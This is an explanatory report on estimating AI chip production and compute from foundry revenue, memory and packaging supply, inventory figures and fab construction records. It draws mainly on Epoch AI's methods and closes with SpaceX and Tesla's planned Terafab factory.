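# Tracking frontier AI compute through chip factories, capacity deals and custom-chip partnerships

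## How an AI chip is made and what each stage leaves to be seen

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Training means fitting a model to data, and the total number of arithmetic operations this takes (FLOP) is the model's training compute. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Developers do both on thousands of AI chips wired together in data centres, so the number of chips a company or country controls roughly limits which models it can train and how many people it can serve.

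No public register of AI chips exists. Designers report revenue for whole business segments, not how many of each chip they sell, and many buyers disclose even less. Governments and outside analysts therefore infer the numbers from company accounts, building permits, supply contracts, trade data and press reports. They can do this because every AI chip goes through many production stages, and the hardest stages have only a few suppliers worldwide, sometimes just one.

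### From design to data centre

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. According to the *Business* section of its fiscal 2026 annual report, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung make its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle final assembly and testing. TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that others design. Google and Amazon also use it to make custom chips, which are AI chips that a company designs for its own use, often with a partner. Google works with Broadcom on its TPU, and Amazon works with Marvell and Alchip on its Trainium.

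Design generally takes years, and outsiders see little of it beyond product roadmaps. Nvidia unveiled its Rubin platform in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. In August 2026, it described the resulting Vera Rubin system as "now in full production" (Nvidia, 2026).

The foundry builds the design in layers on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. The wafer carries the dies, the small rectangles of circuitry that do the computing. The foundry prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a label such as 5 nm or 3 nm. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that the label does not describe the physical size of every feature. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, use a process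 that TSMC markets as 4 nm but that belongs to its 5 nm family.

Some dies on every wafer fail, and the share that works is called the yield. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's estimates of chip components puts yield at 50–85% for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. AI dies are about as large as dies can be. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reports that the processor in Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design that became the field's standard unit for counting compute, measures 814 mm². Lithography tools can print at most 858 mm² (26 by 33 mm) in one exposure. Roughly 60 dies of the H100's size fit on a wafer, so Epoch's range implies that a wafer could yield between 30 and 51 working processors.

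Memory comes from different factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies connected vertically through the silicon, and it sits next to the processor so that data has only millimetres to travel. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM in five working stacks, and the later B300 has 288 GB. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

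Advanced packaging joins processor and memory in one unit. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. The interposer sits on a package substrate, which holds the connections to the circuit board. The industry states the capacity of both packaging lines and fabs (the factories that make chips on wafers) in wafers per month. But a CoWoS wafer holds interposers, each big enough for a whole package, so 10,000 CoWoS wafers and 10,000 logic wafers do not correspond to the same number of chips. Yields in mature CoWoS run at 95–99%, and Epoch assumes somewhat lower yields for the newer version that Blackwell needs. A failed package is costly because the processor and memory attached to it are scrapped too.

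Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build servers. Increasingly they build whole racks, such as Nvidia's liquid-cooled unit with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. The racks go to a data centre, where they can't run until the building, cooling and power connection are ready.

The weeks in the table below are Epoch's working assumptions, counted back from the sale of the finished chip.

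| Stage | Timing | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Years before sale | Product roadmaps; revenue of design partners |
| Logic wafer | Leaves the fab about 10 weeks before sale (range 8–14) | TSMC's quarterly revenue by process node |
| Wafer testing and cutting | Takes 1–4 weeks | Very little; part of the designer's inventory |
| HBM | Enters the package about 8 weeks before sale (range 8–16) | Memory makers' revenue and remarks to investors |
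| Packaging, final assembly and chip testing | Begins about 8 weeks before sale (range 6–10) | Analysts' and press estimates of wafers per month |
| Server assembly and installation | Outside Epoch's estimates | Server makers' accounts, trade data, building permits, power connections |

Epoch AI's figure for the logic wafer is 10 weeks in its methodology, 12 in its *FAQ* and 16 in an analysis of 2025 supply. The methodology counts from the day a wafer leaves the fab and excludes the time it spends inside, which may explain part of the gap. The six weeks between the lowest and highest figures are nearly half a quarter, enough to move a good deal of production into the previous reporting period in quarterly accounts.

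### Why so few suppliers help an outsider

Epoch's central estimate is that TSMC has 90% of the world's logic capacity at 5 nm and below, with a plausible range of 85–95%. TSMC's share of foundry revenue across all nodes is lower but rising. It reached 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026), with Samsung second at 6%. Counterpoint's figure for the second quarter was 73%, close to TrendForce's 72.5%, which was reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Virtually all high-end AI chips use CoWoS advanced packaging. Three companies share the HBM market, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%.

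The practical benefit is that a few sets of published accounts cover most of the world's output. TSMC, a listed company, tells investors every quarter what share of its wafer revenue each node brought in. In the third quarter of 2026 the 2 nm process supplied 8%, and 3, 5 and 7 nm together another 71%. An analyst who divides such revenue by an estimated price per wafer gets a wafer count for TSMC, and only a small correction separates that from a count for the world. With twenty foundries of similar size, half of them privately held, the same exercise would be close to hopeless. A large buyer also has few other places to go, which makes a big secret order hard to arrange. (Proposals for monitoring AI by treaty lean on the same fact.)

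Most of TSMC's advanced wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment rather than AI chips. Epoch thinks that Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm-family wafers than the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) combined. Those four took only 10–12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025 (Epoch's pages differ on the figure), but around 90% of the HBM and nearly as much of the CoWoS capacity. TSMC reports revenue from "high-performance computing", which was 68% of its total in the third quarter of 2026, but that category is broader than AI.

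The best-documented stage is therefore the least informative about AI chips, while TSMC does not disclose its capacity for packaging, where AI dominates. Packaging and memory also deserve closer attention because they have limited how many chips can be finished. A chip needs all its components, so the scarcest one sets the limit. By Epoch's figures, the four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS packaging supply around the turn of 2025. After TSMC expanded capacity, their share fell to about 85% and memory became the limit instead. Logic constrained output less throughout, because AI firms could outbid phone makers for existing wafer supply.

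The concentration is not permanent. In the year to mid-2026, Samsung's share of HBM revenue more than doubled from 15%. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, although these were a laptop processor (Panther Lake) and a phone processor (the Exynos 2600). Chinese manufacturers run a partly separate supply chain and disclose much less about it. For the chips that most American AI developers use, a switch away from TSMC would be hard to miss, because a rival would first need large new capacity.

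### Five questions, each resting on the last

To estimate how much computing power one developer is using for training in one country, an observer has to establish, in order, how much capacity exists, how many AI chips it yields, who owns them, where they are, and what they are used for. The estimate is in effect a product of five factors (capacity, chips per unit of capacity, and the successive shares that belong to the developer, are in the country, and are used for training), so the errors multiply. If every factor is 20% too high, the final figure is about 2.5 times the true value. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Epoch accounts for how errors combine with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain value at random from its range many times and reports the spread of the results. This works for quantities with a sensible range, such as yields and prices, but helps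 less when the analyst does not know who bought something.

Evidence about capacity is the most plentiful. It includes TSMC's revenue by node, memory makers' disclosures, construction of new fabs, and analysts' estimates of wafers per month. For CoWoS, those estimates rose from 13,000–16,000 at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. A common mistake is to assume that a new building is already producing as much as it has room for. When TSMC opened a packaging plant at Zhunan in June 2023, Patel and colleagues calculated that its cleanroom had space for perhaps a million wafers a year, but that the plant was far from having the tools to process them.

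To convert capacity into a number of chips, analysts need die sizes, yields and an estimate of which products the factory is making. They often state the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. The unit makes different chips comparable but hides their components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that two accelerators can differ greatly in the memory, packaging and logic they need, so a forecast in H100-equivalents still has to account for those components.

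Company accounts also give an unclear picture of when chips are made. In 2023 Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before there was capacity to package them, and TSMC stored them almost finished in what is known as a die bank. Patel and colleagues explain that TSMC counts such wafers as work in progress and records no revenue until it completes them, so in the meantime they appear in neither its sales nor the customer's inventory. Nvidia (2026) reported $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026, up from $21.4 billion in January, but a total like that combines memory bought in advance, half-built chips and finished chips awaiting a buyer. Nvidia's supply commitments, which Manufacturing Dive reports rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, are for components for the next several years, many of which have not been made yet.

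Every AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so an estimate of chip sales can be checked against the supply of each. If the estimate implies more CoWoS packaging than TSMC can provide, something in it is wrong. Epoch compares its sales figures with supply in this way. It also advises trusting its annual totals more than any single quarter.

The accounts of factories and chip designers give limited information about who owns the chips. Some of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, who may not be the eventual owners. The owner may not be the user either, since many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. Supply contracts, capacity reservations and public announcements fill some of the gap. In late 2025 Nvidia announced a supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell chips for the US Department of Energy, to be built with Oracle, and said in the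 same release that Anthropic would initially take one gigawatt of computing capacity. Both were plans, not deliveries. To convert Anthropic's gigawatt into a number of chips, an analyst has to assume how much power each chip draws, including cooling and networking. Ownership of custom chips is easier to determine. Epoch assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, on the grounds that each company builds them for its own infrastructure.

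Factory output figures don't show where chips go after they leave the factory. Locating them takes other evidence, such as trade statistics, data-centre permits and data-centre electricity use. A chip can also exist and have an owner without being in any data centre. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025.

How the chips are used is the hardest thing to determine, because the same Nvidia processors handle both training and inference and an operator can switch them between the two. Wafer counts and purchase contracts are not enough to establish the use. Developers' statements provide some evidence, and patterns of power use may too, but Scher and colleagues expect that reliable verification would at first require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

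## Company accounts, and how revenue is converted into chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, has built two linked datasets, largely by dividing companies' published revenue by estimated prices. *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many finished chips each designer has sold. *AI Chip Components* estimates how much logic, memory and packaging those chips needed, then divides those amounts by the world's supply to get each designer's share.

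### What the factories supplied

In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3 nm chips brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue, or $8.01 billion. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer:

$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000 wafers

Dividing again by TSMC's assumed 90% share of advanced capacity gives about 445,000 wafers worldwide. For the 5 nm family, dividing $10.08 billion in revenue by $17,500 a wafer gives 576,000 wafers from TSMC, and the same 90% share implies 640,000 worldwide.

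The revenue comes from TSMC's accounts, but the price is an estimate. Epoch puts the 3 nm price between $17,000 and $22,000 per wafer, so TSMC's output for the quarter could be from 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. TSMC also sells several versions of its 3 nm process, and different customers may pay different prices, so the true average price can change from quarter to quarter while the assumed price stays fixed.

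Memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue on its own, so Epoch works out the size of the market from one supplier at a time:

Global HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share

SK Hynix, for instance, said that HBM made up 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the broader category of memory that includes HBM, in the fourth quarter of 2024. Multiplying the company's DRAM revenue by that percentage gives its HBM revenue, and dividing the result by Counterpoint's estimate of its market share gives the size of the world market. Epoch's figure for the world market in that quarter is $7.5 billion, rising to $11.2 billion a year later. Its quarterly figures total $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, very close to the $18 billion and $35 billion that Micron has given for the whole market. This match is only weak evidence that Epoch's figures are accurate,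 because Epoch checked them against Micron's totals while building them.

For packaging, Epoch takes analysts' and press estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

### What the designers sold

Nvidia reports revenue from computing products separately from networking revenue. Computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. To convert this into chip counts, Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. In the last quarter of that year, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue. At Epoch's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the GB200, the first widely sold Blackwell product, that would correspond to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.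 Some of Nvidia's sales include the server around the chip, which raises revenue per chip, so Epoch widens its price ranges.

A statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allowed a rare check of Epoch's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million GPUs, counting the two dies in each package separately, so reading it as a number of packages would double the Blackwell total. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is within 3% of Huang's, but its Blackwell count is 15% too low. The split between generations matters because a Blackwell has more than twice the computing power of a Hopper.

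Epoch's estimate for Amazon was less accurate. Amazon doesn't break out revenue from Trainium, so Epoch started from two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi, which it thought held about a million Trainium2 chips, and guessed what share of the total they represented. In January 2026 it published an estimate of 2.5 million chips. A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times that figure, and the excess was equivalent to more than 700,000 H100s at Epoch's rate of 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100. Epoch now relies mainly on Amazon's figure.

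The calculation for AMD is much the same as for Nvidia, while the estimate for Google's TPUs starts from Broadcom's revenue. Where Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval for sales, the upper end is typically about twice the lower. That is precise enough to tell whether a company has 500,000 chips or 5 million, but much less useful for deciding whether one company has overtaken another.

### Timing, unsold stock and write-downs

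Factories make most of the parts in Nvidia's chips in the quarter before Nvidia sells them. Epoch therefore shifts demand back by 10 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for memory and packaging. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch assigns 10/13 (77%) of the logic to the previous quarter and the rest to the quarter of sale. For memory and packaging, it rounds the split to two-thirds and one-third. If a designer sells a million chips between April and June, the model places the logic wafers for 770,000 of them between January and March.

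Each lag has to match how the supply is counted. TSMC books revenue when it ships finished wafers, so Epoch counts logic when a wafer is finished. Packaging supply measures the capacity of the packaging lines, so Epoch counts a chip from when it enters the line.

Chips that a designer has made but not yet sold need a separate correction, because they have used up components without producing revenue. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of half-built products and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Accounting rules value inventory at production cost, which is far below the selling price. Epoch attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips and divides that value by an estimated production cost per chip. Reuters reported 700,000 unsold H200s, which at $3,480 each would account for about $2.4 billion, more than a quarter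 of the finished goods.

The half-built products are harder to interpret because Nvidia doesn't say how many have reached packaging. A bare processor die has used only logic capacity, while a chip in packaging has also used memory and packaging capacity. Epoch AI assumes in its methodology that 70% have reached packaging, with a range of 55–82%, based on the time a chip spends at each stage. In a separate analysis of 2025 supply, it assumes 50%.

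The uncertainty is even wider for AMD. Epoch thinks AI chips could be anywhere from 15% to 70% of AMD's inventory, because the company also holds large stocks of server processors. Google and Amazon leave finished chips with their manufacturing partners, so unsold stock doesn't appear on their own balance sheets. Epoch therefore extends their 2025 production trends into early 2026, using Broadcom's revenue guidance for Google, and accepts that this probably understates what they used.

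Export controls can also keep manufactured chips out of the sales figures. The H20 was a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia sold in China until the United States restricted it in April 2025. Nvidia then wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch divides this by the estimated production cost to get 600,000–700,000 chips, nearly two quarters' worth of H20 sales at the earlier rate. A count based on revenue alone would miss all of them. Many of their components date from late 2024, several months before the write-down appeared in the accounts.

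Other reports had also independently put the number of stranded H20s at 600,000–700,000. This is good evidence for Epoch's estimate that an H20 costs roughly $3,000 to make. It doesn't test the selling prices behind the sales estimates, or the production cost of Blackwell, which has a more complicated package.

AMD took a similar write-down of $800 million on its MI308X, then reversed $360 million of it when export licences allowed it to sell some of the chips. Epoch treats the sold and unsold chips as one batch and excludes the later sales from its ordinary count to avoid counting them twice.

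### From packaging wafers to computing power

Once Epoch has a number of chips, it converts them into components with three formulas:

Logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per logic wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = (chips × GB per chip × price per GB) ÷ packaging yield

"Chips per logic wafer" means the number of dies on a wafer divided by the number of dies in each chip. All three formulas include packaging yield to account for the parts lost when a package fails.

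To estimate chip output from factory capacity, an observer reverses the packaging formula, multiplying wafers by packages per wafer and by yield. Suppose that TSMC packages 10,000 CoWoS wafers, all for Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the cost of packaging one B200 at $1,100, and the components methodology gives a price of $17,000 per wafer for the type of CoWoS that Blackwell uses. Dividing the wafer price by the packaging cost gives about 15.5 working B200s per wafer, or about 155,000 from 10,000 wafers. This figure already accounts for yield, because Epoch AI derived the $1,100 by spreading TSMC's packaging revenue over good packages only.

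Epoch converts these chips to H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations that each chip can perform per second. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the processing performance of 75,000 B200s at 1.7 times that of 100,000 H200s, which makes one B200 worth about 2.3 H200s. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, so the same ratio applies to the H100, and 155,000 B200s come to roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents.

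A forecast from the bank UBS gives a noticeably lower estimate. UBS expected Nvidia to need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and make more than 7.4 million GPUs, or about 11 per wafer, according to Huanqiu's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40% 台积电产能难满足*. At that rate, 10,000 wafers would yield 109,000 chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents if all of them were B200s. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because UBS's forecast included the newer Rubin chips and some wafers packaged late in the year become finished chips in the next. Still, an observer who knew the exact number of wafers could misjudge computing power by 40% depending on which published rate they used. Uncertainty about yield alone could cause an error that large. Epoch considers packaging yields for the B200 from 65% to 95%, and a wafer gives almost one and a half times as many chips at the top of that range as at the bottom.

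The same 155,000 chips use a far larger share of the world's supply of packaging and memory than of logic. The table's assumptions are central values or midpoints of Epoch's ranges: 192 GB of HBM per chip at $15 per GB, a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%. Each B200 needs two dies and a wafer holds about 60, so one wafer is enough for about 30 chips before losses.

| Component | Calculation | Amount needed | Share of world supply, Q4 2025 |
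|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 155,000 ÷ 15.5 | 10,000 wafers | About 5% |
| HBM | 155,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.8 | About $560 million | About 5% |
| Logic | 155,000 ÷ (30 × 0.6 × 0.8) | About 10,800 wafers | About 1% of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers |

### Why logic fabs are a poor measure of AI chips

Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, 90% of the world's HBM by value and 10% of advanced logic. Nvidia used 58.5% of the packaging, 69% of the HBM and 7.4% of the logic. Its spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, partly because each new chip carried much more memory.

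The four designers used about a tenth of the logic wafers, so a 10% error in a count of those wafers would be as large as the designers' entire use. Fab output also understates how fast their use grew. By Epoch's figures, the world's supply of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, from 2.5 million to 3.8 million. The four designers' share rose from 7.1% to 10%, so the number of wafers they used more than doubled.

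AI companies can outbid other customers for wafers because logic is a small part of what their chips cost. It accounts for less than 15% of the roughly $6,400 that Epoch estimates a B200 costs to make. If Nvidia's wafer prices doubled, each B200 would cost less than $1,000 more to make, and it sells for $30,000 or more. A maker of mid-priced phones would find a doubling much harder to absorb. IFP cites reports that some customers have offered TSMC double the regular price to secure supply.

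### How the best indicator changes with the bottleneck

The most informative component is usually the scarcest one, because AI companies buy nearly all of it. Early in 2025 that was packaging, but by the end of the year it was memory. The four designers used about 85% of the HBM in the first quarter and 97% in the fourth. An observer who kept tracking packaging through 2025 could have overestimated chip production, because TSMC's packaging capacity grew quickly but there wasn't enough memory to fill all the new lines. Epoch attributes the memory shortage to Blackwell chips carrying more HBM and to US export controls in December 2024, which sharply reduced China's purchases and left more of the supply for American designers to buy.

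The limiting component also determines how many chips of one type must be given up to make another. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s if HBM supply can't grow. Memory capacity alone explains this estimate. An H200 has 141 GB of the same kind of HBM that the B200 uses, so 100,000 H200s contain enough for about 73,000 B200s at 192 GB each. The ratio would be different if logic were the limit, because the B200 needs two large dies and the H200 needs one.

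In 2026 logic chips became scarce as well. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a March analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that nearly all the main AI chips were moving to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time, including Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's newest TPUs. It forecast that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC couldn't add capacity quickly because it had run short of cleanroom space, and new buildings take years.

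If those forecasts are right, TSMC's 3 nm revenue is becoming a reasonable guide to AI chip production. It was a very poor one in 2024, when Nvidia's chips used the 5 nm family and phones and PCs took most 3 nm wafers. But the 60% includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, so accelerators alone take less. Chiam and colleagues also expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins during 2026, so tracking only 3 nm would miss the larger part of Nvidia's output.

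TSMC can also make more AI chips without increasing its total wafer count, by shifting capacity in the same fabs from other customers. Smartphone makers were due to receive 437,000 of its 3 nm wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of these to AI would be enough for 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if memory and packaging were available.

Analysts disagreed in 2026 about how constrained packaging was. Chiam and colleagues thought it was easing, partly because TSMC saw no point in building packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make. IFP, writing in the same month, counted all three components as severely constrained, although for packaging it relied in part on remarks TSMC had made in 2025. Chiam and colleagues' view of the trend seems more reliable, since they compared planned packaging with planned wafer output. They also report that Nvidia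 used Amkor to package some H200s, and that Trainium and the TPU were both adopting an alternative from Intel. As chip designers make more use of other packagers, TSMC's CoWoS capacity will cover a smaller share of the world's AI chips than it did in 2025.

Epoch AI's component estimates don't reach this period. Its *Downloads* page dates the latest data file to 23 July 2026, but in November its documentation still gave the fourth quarter of 2025 as the end of the series. The figures of 87%, 90% and 10% are therefore the newest in the dataset, and the logic figure is probably well out of date.

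### How well the estimates hold up

SemiAnalysis has made its own count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers for 2025. Epoch's figures are higher in every quarter:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Wafer price that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
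| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

The last column divides TSMC's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's count. In two quarters the result is above $22,000, the top of Epoch's range, so $20,000 may be a little low. The two firms' estimates agree well enough for most purposes, but the agreement is weaker evidence if SemiAnalysis also began with TSMC's revenue, because the firms would then differ only in the price they assume.

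Epoch's packaging estimates are mostly close to outside ones. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch's 187,000, and AMD's in 2025 at 52,000, against Epoch's 55,000. The largest gap is for Google's TPU in 2024, which JP Morgan put at 70,000 wafers and Epoch at 51,000. JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's orders, which may include chips for Meta. Not all of Epoch's checks are independent, because it takes its figure for total packaging capacity partly from the trade site SemiWiki and then cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares as confirmation.

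The choice of lag affects the results by a few percentage points. Epoch's separate analysis of 2025 assumes logic is made 16 weeks before sale instead of 10, so it compares the year's chips with wafers made roughly between September 2024 and August 2025. TSMC was growing, so the earlier period had fewer wafers. The four designers' share of logic comes out at 12% instead of 10%, though that analysis also treats inventory differently. Most advanced logic went elsewhere under either estimate.

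An error in the assumed memory price could distort the estimate more. The HBM market total is in dollars, but Epoch starts with the designers' use in gigabytes and converts it to dollars at an assumed price. If the true price in 2025 was 10% higher than assumed, the designers' share would rise from 90% to 99%, leaving only 1% for all other buyers.

To account for such uncertainties, Epoch AI runs its Monte Carlo simulation 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 90% of results. In about 5% of runs, the four designers use more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible. Almost no runs exceed the packaging supply for the full year, but Epoch reports that a meaningful share exceed it in the first quarter.

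The ranges are probably somewhat too narrow. In its analysis of 2025 supply, Epoch draws each uncertain value independently, so a price that is too high will often be paired with a yield that is too low, and the errors cancel. But real errors can share a cause, for example when several inputs rely on the same analyst firm's figures. A simulation also can't correct a mistaken assumption about who uses what, as the Trainium2 estimate showed.

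Some evidence for the method comes from the supply it can't assign to any of the four designers. Epoch advises against reading this remainder as spare capacity, since it also includes other companies' purchases and error. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the remainder for HBM was unusually large, at about $2.65 billion, or 36% of the market. SemiAnalysis had separately estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December, just before US controls took effect. Assuming 16 GB per stack and $12–15 per GB, Epoch values these at $1.3–1.7 billion, which is at least half of the unexplained amount. In the next quarter, the remainder fell to about $940 million.

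## New factories, from announcement to production

Factory construction gives a much earlier view of future chip supply than company accounts, which record chips already made. An advanced fab takes about four years to build, and its owner has to deal with tax offices, regulators and utilities along the way. The timings in the table come from a few projects in Arizona and Texas, so they are only a rough guide to fabs elsewhere.

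| Stage | Timing | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 4–5 years before volume production | An intention and a target date |
| Subsidy or tax filing | Within months of the announcement, sometimes before it | The site and the planned spending |
| Land purchase and environmental permits | Before construction or alongside it | Control of the site; limits on emissions |
| Power and water connections | During construction | A ceiling on the size of the campus |
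| Shell | 2–3 years to build | Room for tools |
| Tool deliveries | Begin 9–24 months before volume production | That the owner expects to produce soon |
| Test production | Up to a year for a new process | Whether the process works at that site |
| Volume production | | Wafers for sale, but not which chips are on them |

### What each stage proves

Tax filings are the most detailed early evidence. In Texas, companies can apply for a limit on school property taxes under the state's JETI programme, and the state comptroller publishes the applications. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes TSMC's application for a site in Brazos County. TSMC would spend $8.6 billion on buildings from 2027 to 2029 and $14 billion on machinery and equipment from 2029 to 2032, including $9 billion in 2030 alone. Commercial production would start in 2031.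 Observers can compare this schedule with each year's progress at the site.

TSMC's application for a tax break doesn't oblige it to buy the land or build anything. The company projects 2,099 direct jobs, but the tax agreement would require only 35, and the comptroller's office hasn't audited the projections. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could build elsewhere, because the comptroller has to find that the tax break is a compelling factor in the choice of site.

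Environmental permits can reveal details a company hasn't announced. In November 2026, Bloomberg obtained an air-quality application for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans at Starbase, its launch site in Texas. Hindustan Times' *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems* reports that SpaceX named its fuel-cell supplier, put the cells' capacity at 4.3 gigawatts and disclosed that it would use the site to train an AI model. A single permit can also mislead. TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026) describes another application for the same complex, which covers 35 gas turbines with a capacity of 748 megawatts, so someone who saw only that application would have missed most of the planned power supply.

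Utility records for fabs have a similar weakness because they often cover a whole campus. An Arizona filing reportedly puts the power demand of TSMC's Phoenix site at about 1.9 gigawatts when complete. That figure indicates the site's final scale, but not how much power any one fab will use or when.

Satellite images are most useful while the shell is going up. They can show cleared land, foundations, the main building and the cooling and gas plants around it, and a series of dated images can show whether work has stalled. They can't show whether there are tools inside. Texas Instruments, which mostly makes analogue chips rather than AI processors, broke ground at Sherman, Texas, in 2022 and opened its first fab there in December 2025. Both that fab and a second one there might look finished from above, but Bach reports in *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman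 site* that the second, though largely in place, was waiting for demand.

Tool deliveries are better evidence that production is close. In TSMC's Texas plan, machinery and equipment make up 62% of the budget, although that category includes power and cleanroom systems as well as chipmaking tools. A company that has installed its tools has spent most of the money, and idle tools lose value quickly. ASML's EUV machines are especially informative because leading-edge fabs need them. But ASML reports its sales by region, not by fab, so outsiders usually depend on the chipmaker or the press to learn where a machine went. (Tool imports matter more for tracking China.)

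A factory without ASML's latest machines may still be advanced. These High-NA EUV tools print finer features than the previous type and cost about twice as much, at more than €350 million each. In April 2026, a TSMC executive said the company would hold off buying them until 2029 to save money, 정 reports in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*. TSMC can therefore open several advanced fabs without them.

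Once the tools are installed, the operator runs test wafers and adjusts the process until enough of the dies work. Outsiders learn little about this stage beyond what the company tells investors. It can take about a year for a new process. TSMC, for example, expects its A14 process to enter early "risk" production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A fab that copies an established process can be quicker. TSMC planned to start moving tools into its second Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to begin volume production of 3 nm chips there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

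### Terafab

Terafab is a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla, both led by Elon Musk, plan to build in Texas. They want to make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site. In March 2026 they planned to build it beside Tesla's headquarters in Austin, and an early estimate of the cost was $20 billion (24 Канал, *Ілон Маск будує гігантську фабрику чипів*). Intel joined the project in April. The same month, SpaceX broke ground in Austin on a research facility meant to prepare for the main factory (Jalopnik, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*, 2026).

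By May the main site had moved to Grimes County, north-west of Houston. SpaceX applied for a tax break there for a project that would cost $55 billion in its initial phases and up to $119 billion with every planned expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*. When the companies formally announced the site on 6 August, they put the first phase at $16.8 billion, which is 14% of the $119 billion that appeared in many headlines.

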